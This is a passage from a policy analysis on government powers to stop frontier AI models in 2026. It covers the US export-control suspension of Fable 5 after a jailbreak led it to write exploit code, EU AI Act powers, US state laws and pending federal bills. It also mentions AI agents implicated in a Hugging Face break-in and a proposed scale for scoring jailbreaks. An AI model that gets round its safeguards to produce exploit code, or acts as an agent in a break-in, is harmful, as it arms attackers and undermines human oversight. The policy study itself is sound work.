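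The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described this as making a cyber weapon usable. Sacks said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", FOX Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

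Anthropic disputed how dangerous the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the jailbreak narrow and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested eight other models and that all of them could produce the exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. This account has more technical detail than the government's, though Anthropic ran the tests itself. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

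### Is using a model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something. The bureau doesn't have to consult anyone first, and had previously used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out two problems with using one here.

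The smaller problem is that the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted nationals of every foreign country, including allies, and identified no military-intelligence use of the models.

It is also doubtful that answering a user's question with a model on an American server counts as an export. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

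The government could reply that distillation lets users copy some of the model's abilities through its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. People can reconstruct the source code from object code with a lot of work, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein suggests, as another basis, that a particular answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberattack tool. But the letter named the models and didn't list any dangerous kinds of answer. He also points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the existing law clearly covered it.

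A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

Withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule had made the department's position harder, because that rule would have created an export category for model weights. Even a sound export power would fit this problem badly. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so American hospitals and software companies lost access along with everyone else. If it could have checked, an American criminal could still have used the jailbreak.

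### A voluntary order ten days earlier

On 2 June, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were strong enough to qualify.

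Section 3 of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and Commerce used one of those powers for its letter, so the letter neither relied on the order nor violated it. The voluntary framework was not due until August.

The distinction may not have reassured other developers much. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The government needs no legal power to make a request, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused one.

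Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, calls this a licensing system in all but name, in which nobody knows the requirements for a licence. The author expected the government to refuse every general release until it had a standard, but Fable 5 returned on 1 July without a public one. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the licence requirement, so these commitments are more than voluntary, although no law defines what would count as breaking them.

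### What the EU can order

Article 92 of the AI Act empowers the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate models. The Commission would normally request information first, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic. If the answers are insufficient to judge compliance, the Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of the member states. It can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

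Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Under the article, a restriction or recall need only be necessary and appropriate, but a court would probably expect the Commission to have tried something milder first. The Act's term for all these measures is "requests", but a provider that ignores one faces the same maximum fine as it would for neglecting its safety duties.

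The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. This resembles the bargain between Anthropic and Commerce, except that a statute describes the procedure and the EU courts can review the decision.

By December, the Commission had not publicly restricted any frontier model under this power. The power probably doesn't reach most training, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all apply to models on the market, and the Act's disputed research exclusion covers much of the work before that point. The Commission would have a better case for a model already on the market, because its guidelines treat later training by the same provider as part of that model's life cycle. It could therefore argue that the power covers a dangerous training run on the released Astra.

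### No such power in the states

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois lets an official halt a training run or a release.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban does not appear to have survived the later amendment that brought the act close to California's text. In California, the governor's expert panel has proposed what CalMatters calls a "kill switch" for dangerous releases, but the legislature has not acted on it.

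The grades below are for the power to stop a model, which some jurisdictions have at one stage and not at another.

| Jurisdiction | Can officials stop training? | Can officials stop release or sale? | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Doubtful | Yes | Binding but narrow |
| United States, federal | No clear power | Access by foreign nationals, on contested legal grounds | Binding but narrow |
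| California, New York, Illinois | No | No | Voluntary |
| China | Not under the generative AI measures | Yes, for services offered to the public | Binding but narrow |
| United Kingdom | No | No | Voluntary |

The EU's grade is narrow because its power begins only when a model reaches the market, while most of the year's serious breaches happened during tests and training. The power would have come too late for those breaches, or would never have applied.

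### The developers' case for a statutory power

Some of the strongest support for government powers comes from the companies that would be subject to them. On the day of the letter, Anthropic wrote that government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent statutory process. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. OpenAI's proposals include a binding national framework and compulsory testing before release, according to The Decoder.

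The June episode supports their case. The government thought it had found an emergency and had no law designed for one, so it stretched an export law. A statute written for such emergencies could have required it to give reasons, specify the danger and allow a quick appeal. The government may well intervene in the next emergency too, whether or not Congress has passed one of the pending bills on suspending dangerous systems.

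In September, Amodei went further and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His plan relied on outside evaluators and coordination between companies and between countries. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, posted their support, according to Mondaq. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could help.

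Competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law by holding back their products, so Amodei asked for a narrow exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and warned of "moat digging", or keeping smaller competitors out. His suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the companies that are ahead. If a public authority ordered every developer to stop at the same point, they would not need a private agreement, though large companies might still lobby over where that point should be.

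### Three different measures of danger

There is no agreed test for when to stop a model, and any statute would need one. Each decision in 2026 had a different basis. OpenAI slowed Astra because of its capabilities. Commerce restricted Fable 5 because someone had found a way around its safeguards. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved when given a task and a set of limits.

A model can be alarming by one of these measures and reassuring by another. Astra was better at hacking than any other model OpenAI had built and, in the company's tests, its best-behaved. A law based only on ability would have kept it off the market indefinitely. If the law had considered only behaviour, it might not have accounted for what a criminal could do with the model.

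Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. Such a scale would help a regulator explain a decision, but the companies writing it sell models themselves, and it covers only one of the three measures.

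### Arbitrary use and foreign rivals

A government that can stop a model can use that power to punish its developer. Rozenshtein describes the letter as standardless and based on contested facts. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that the motive was political. These facts are a stronger argument against unlimited discretion than against a statute, because a regulator that had to publish its criteria and apply them to every developer would find it much harder to single one out.

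Companies have also argued that compulsory testing would put them behind Chinese developers that face no equivalent requirement, as The Next Web reported when Trump signed the June order. How much of their lead they would lose depends heavily on how long a stop lasts. If the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, an 18-day suspension uses up between about 7% and 15% of that lead. A regulator that took six months over each model could use up most or all of it. Hyperdimensional adds that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so a delay of even a few weeks is expensive. These losses are a reason to set short deadlines, after which a suspension would lapse unless the regulator could justify it.

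The same essay warns that restricting public access leaves the best models with the government and a few large companies, which already have the most power. A statute that covered only release would make this worse in one respect, because the developer could keep using the blocked model. Its staff might run thousands of copies with the safeguards off to write code and train the next version. To prevent this, a stop order would also have to cover internal use, and officials would need a way to check that the developer complied.

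## Why the gaps persist

California can't stop a training run because no rule gives it that power. Many other gaps exist even though there is a rule, because what happened doesn't meet the conditions that trigger the rule, the rule hasn't taken effect yet, or officials can't find out whether anyone obeys it.

| What is wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| No rule | Notice to victims abroad; duties of outside evaluators; power to stop a model in the US states; a detailed federal standard for securing weights |
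| Narrow trigger or scope | Incident reports in California and the EU; EU duties before release; claims over break-ins that nobody intended; open-weight models below the compute thresholds |
| Late start | The Illinois audit; incident reports in New York and Illinois; EU fines, which began after the Hugging Face breach |
| Weak enforcement | California's summaries of internal-use risk, which officials can't compare with the full assessments |

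Narrow triggers mattered most in 2026 because they excluded the break-ins that made the news. Late start dates matter less in the long run. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers 20 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so timing would not prevent a fine for a similar breach today. Some gaps have both causes, such as those in New York and Illinois, where reporting duties start late and share California's narrow definition.

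It is too early to say much about enforcement. If an incident doesn't qualify for reporting, the regulator receives no report, so there is no evidence of how well it would have responded.

At least six explanations for these gaps are plausible. None of them fits every case.

### Borrowed definitions

Legislators often adapt existing laws. The EU's AI Act borrows from product-safety law, where the usual test is whether a product hurt someone or damaged something, and its list of serious incidents applies much the same test to AI. This borrowing explains the EU's reporting gap fairly well.

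That explanation doesn't account for California's reporting trigger, which mostly requires an injury. Before enacting it, the legislature had passed a risk-based trigger in SB 1047, which was vetoed. That bill would have made an incident reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

Some older regimes require reporting before harm occurs. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites the International Health Regulations, which require governments to pass on warning signals within a fixed time, while the facts are still uncertain. Legislators who wanted a model for reporting near misses could have found one in those regulations.

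### What only the developer knows

Developers also hold most of the information that regulators need. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told it. An agency in that position has to rely on developers to report on themselves.

Regulators' ignorance of the technology can't explain why the reporting duties are so narrow, because ignorance is a reason to require more reports. It also doesn't explain the withdrawal of the 2025 export rule. Commerce Department officials knew enough to write detailed security conditions, and when the next administration withdrew the rule, it didn't claim that they had misunderstood the technology.

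### Waiting for evidence

Lawmakers may also be waiting for better evidence, a problem that Singer and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Incident reporting fits this account. No law required OpenAI to report its near misses before the Hugging Face attack, so legislators considering reporting laws at the time couldn't learn from them. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for later laws, but it can prolong the dilemma because its definition of a reportable incident excluded the most informative incident of its first year.

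A lack of evidence explains the missing audits less well. Audits produce evidence, so a legislature that mainly lacked evidence would have had good reason to keep the audit requirement that California's legislature removed from SB 53.

Lack of evidence is also a weaker explanation now than it was in 2024, because developers have since disclosed many incidents. California's legislature was out of session for most of autumn 2026, so its failure to respond by early December doesn't prove much. If legislators leave the definition unchanged in 2027, lack of evidence won't be a convincing reason.

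### Costs for a few, benefits for many

Mengesha's explanation is economic. A company that prepares for failure pays for monitoring, standby staff and slower releases, while most of the benefit goes to others. Each company thus has a reason to do less than would be best for everyone and hope its rivals do more. Managers also dislike precise promises about when they will act, because vague ones leave them freer in dealing with regulators and competitors.

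Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players share a loss if their total contributions are too small. Contributions collapse when players don't know how much is enough, even among those who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI developers also don't know where the dangerous threshold is, or what their competitors would do on reaching it. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause fits this pattern.

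The cost of preparedness only partly explains the gap that the Medicare breach exposed. OpenAI's search for such incidents was expensive and mostly benefited other organisations, so companies have little incentive to carry one out without a legal duty. But once OpenAI had found the breach, an email to Australia would have cost almost nothing, so cost can't explain why no law required one.

As a partial remedy, Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans. An independent panel would choose scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do in those scenarios and what would trigger those actions. A public authority would check the plans for conflicts and gaps. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would forfeit if they failed to act as promised.

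Such a registry might have helped in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare evidence to work out whose agents were responsible. It wouldn't require anyone to agree on how likely a disaster is. But companies could file vague plans, just as they can publish vague safety frameworks. Mengesha proposes rewarding better plans with benefits such as access to public computing resources, but that would require officials who can tell a good plan from a bad one.

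### What changed between the bills and the laws

The other two explanations are political. States and countries may fear that strict rules will drive developers elsewhere, and companies may persuade legislators to weaken a bill before it passes. Evidence of both should appear in the successive versions of a bill.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, as enacted | RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
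|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an incident be reportable without injury or damage? | Yes, if it raises the risk of critical harm | Only in some cases of deception | Yes, if it is evidence of a raised risk | Much as in SB 53 |
| Normal deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |

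In his September 2024 veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that SB 1047 selected models by size and cost, although smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also called for rules based on empirical analysis. SB 53, which replaced the bill, addressed the second point by following the approach of an expert report he had commissioned. Despite his first objection, it still selects models by training compute. It also added a revenue threshold for most duties and dropped the audit and the release ban.

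This suggests that the stated objection was not the only reason. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in a letter warning that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Most of the leading American developers are based in the state, so the governor could hardly ignore that warning, whether or not he believed it.

The clearest evidence of industry influence is a legislative analysis that gives opponents' concerns as the reason for removing the audit requirement from SB 53. New York's amendment to the RAISE Act is harder to interpret. It cut the maximum penalties by 90% and removed the release ban, as a lobbyist would have wanted, but a decision simply to match California would have led to roughly the same changes. The amendment's text doesn't show which explanation is correct, and both may be.

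The Commerce Department justified withdrawing the export rule partly by the danger it posed to American innovation, which is consistent with a fear of losing developers. General AI laws offer some evidence of the same fear. Colorado's governor had reservations about the effect on innovation when he signed his state's broad AI Act in 2024, and Texas began with a similar bill but enacted a narrower one, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

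But this fear doesn't explain why California, which has more to lose than any other state, was the first to pass a frontier safety law. Illinois could then have copied California's law, but it went further and required an audit.

### The federal attempt to override state laws

Federal law can override, or "preempt", state law. A single national rule would end the competition between states, because a developer couldn't avoid it by moving from California to Texas. But it wouldn't end the competition with China, the rivalry the Trump administration talks about most.

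Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The administration has since used other means:

- An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
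- On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state laws. It said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported, but could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers.
- In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI Act, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled.
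- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement which argues that federal law already overrides state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict.

None of these measures repeals a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to repeal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's act dealt with automated decisions about people, such as hiring, rather than frontier safety. As of early December 2026, California's SB 53 is still in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to start on schedule.

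Pressure has worked better than litigation in at least one frontier case. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back in 2027.

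Supporters of an override complain that companies face different rules in different states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that overriding such laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. The complaint is probably fair for a company that has to follow many different rules on chatbots and hiring, but it is weak for frontier safety, where the three main state laws are nearly identical.

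### Developers that ask for regulation

Lobbying alone seems not to explain the gaps, since two leading developers have called for stronger regulation. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked for a stronger SB 53, including compulsory monitoring during training and evaluation. In September it called for mandatory federal rules. Anthropic had already said that government should be able to block unsafe releases. No US statute clearly provides that power, and opposition from these two companies is a poor explanation for its absence.

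Opposition also fails sometimes. The CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto the state's 2026 AI law, but he signed it. In Congress, Representative Sam Liccardo said that disclosure and third-party audits had support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Companies may still have selfish reasons to ask for rules. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name a company. Anthropic's chief executive had just asked for such an exemption. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw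 no need for one to discuss safety with competitors, so Ferguson's argument applies less directly to OpenAI's requests for rules.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller rival developer in Canada, made a broader complaint. He wrote that a small group of "commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules.

Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on its details. OpenAI already monitors its training runs, so it loses little if its competitors have to do the same. A new company might struggle to pay for monitoring, but most of SB 53's duties apply only above its revenue threshold, so they do little to keep start-ups out. A licence that every developer needed before training would be a much stronger barrier. Ferguson's suspicion is a good reason to examine who would be exempt from a proposed rule, but a rule can benefit OpenAI and still close a gap.

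### The bills in Congress

The most important federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their June draft, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, licensed auditors would have audited large developers every six months, and violations would have carried penalties of up to $1 million each per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A 30-day violation could have cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

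As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of changes that would keep any state law more protective than the federal one. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte hasn't agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. The full text of her version was not public at the end of November.

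Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several other proposals that bear on the gaps:

| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, audits and emergency orders to suspend a model's development, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A duty to be able to shut systems down, and government power to order it after certain catastrophic incidents |
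| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause in advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists |
| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Lawsuits against developers and operators over hacking |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal standards for organisations that use AI agents |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Voluntary reporting of flaws |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover training and internal use, which the EU's power probably doesn't. But the Commerce Secretary could use it only against an "imminent catastrophic risk". The June draft used California's casualty and damage figures to define catastrophic risk. If the bill keeps that definition, the Secretary would have to argue that a breach like the one at Hugging Face was a sign of much worse to come.

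None of these bills is law, and those that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then hold majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is well beyond those majorities. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive law could pass within 12 months, and the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center didn't expect one to be signed within a year, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

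### How copying spreads a gap

New York and Illinois had good reasons to follow California. Their legislators could start from a text that had already survived opposition, and companies that operate nationally prefer one set of definitions.

A legislature that copies a definition also copies its gaps. California's definition of a critical safety incident had not yet applied to any well-known case when New York adopted it. By the time the Hugging Face breach exposed the definition's weakness, two other states had put it into law or were about to. From January 2027, three states will require incident reporting, but a breach like the one at Hugging Face will probably fall outside all three laws.

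Fiefia defends state legislation by calling the states "laboratories of democracy", which can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. That is a good argument for the Illinois audit, which no other state requires, but a weaker one for incident reporting, because three states trying the same approach learn little more than one would. Fiefia's own Utah bill used California's compute and revenue thresholds and its 15-day deadline.

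When states copy a definition from one another, a mistake in it also becomes harder to correct. If California alone widened its definition, developers would have to follow different rules in different states, and the complaint that state laws form a patchwork would become more accurate. But New York and Illinois might copy the correction as readily as they copied the original.

Much therefore depends on what federal law Congress passes, if any. A law that blocked state rules on incident reporting could keep a narrow definition in force nationwide until Congress changed it. Under Trahan's version, states could still adopt a wider definition, but somebody would have to decide when a state's rule counts as "more protective". For example, it would be hard to say whether a 72-hour deadline with a narrow trigger is more protective than a 15-day deadline with a wide one.
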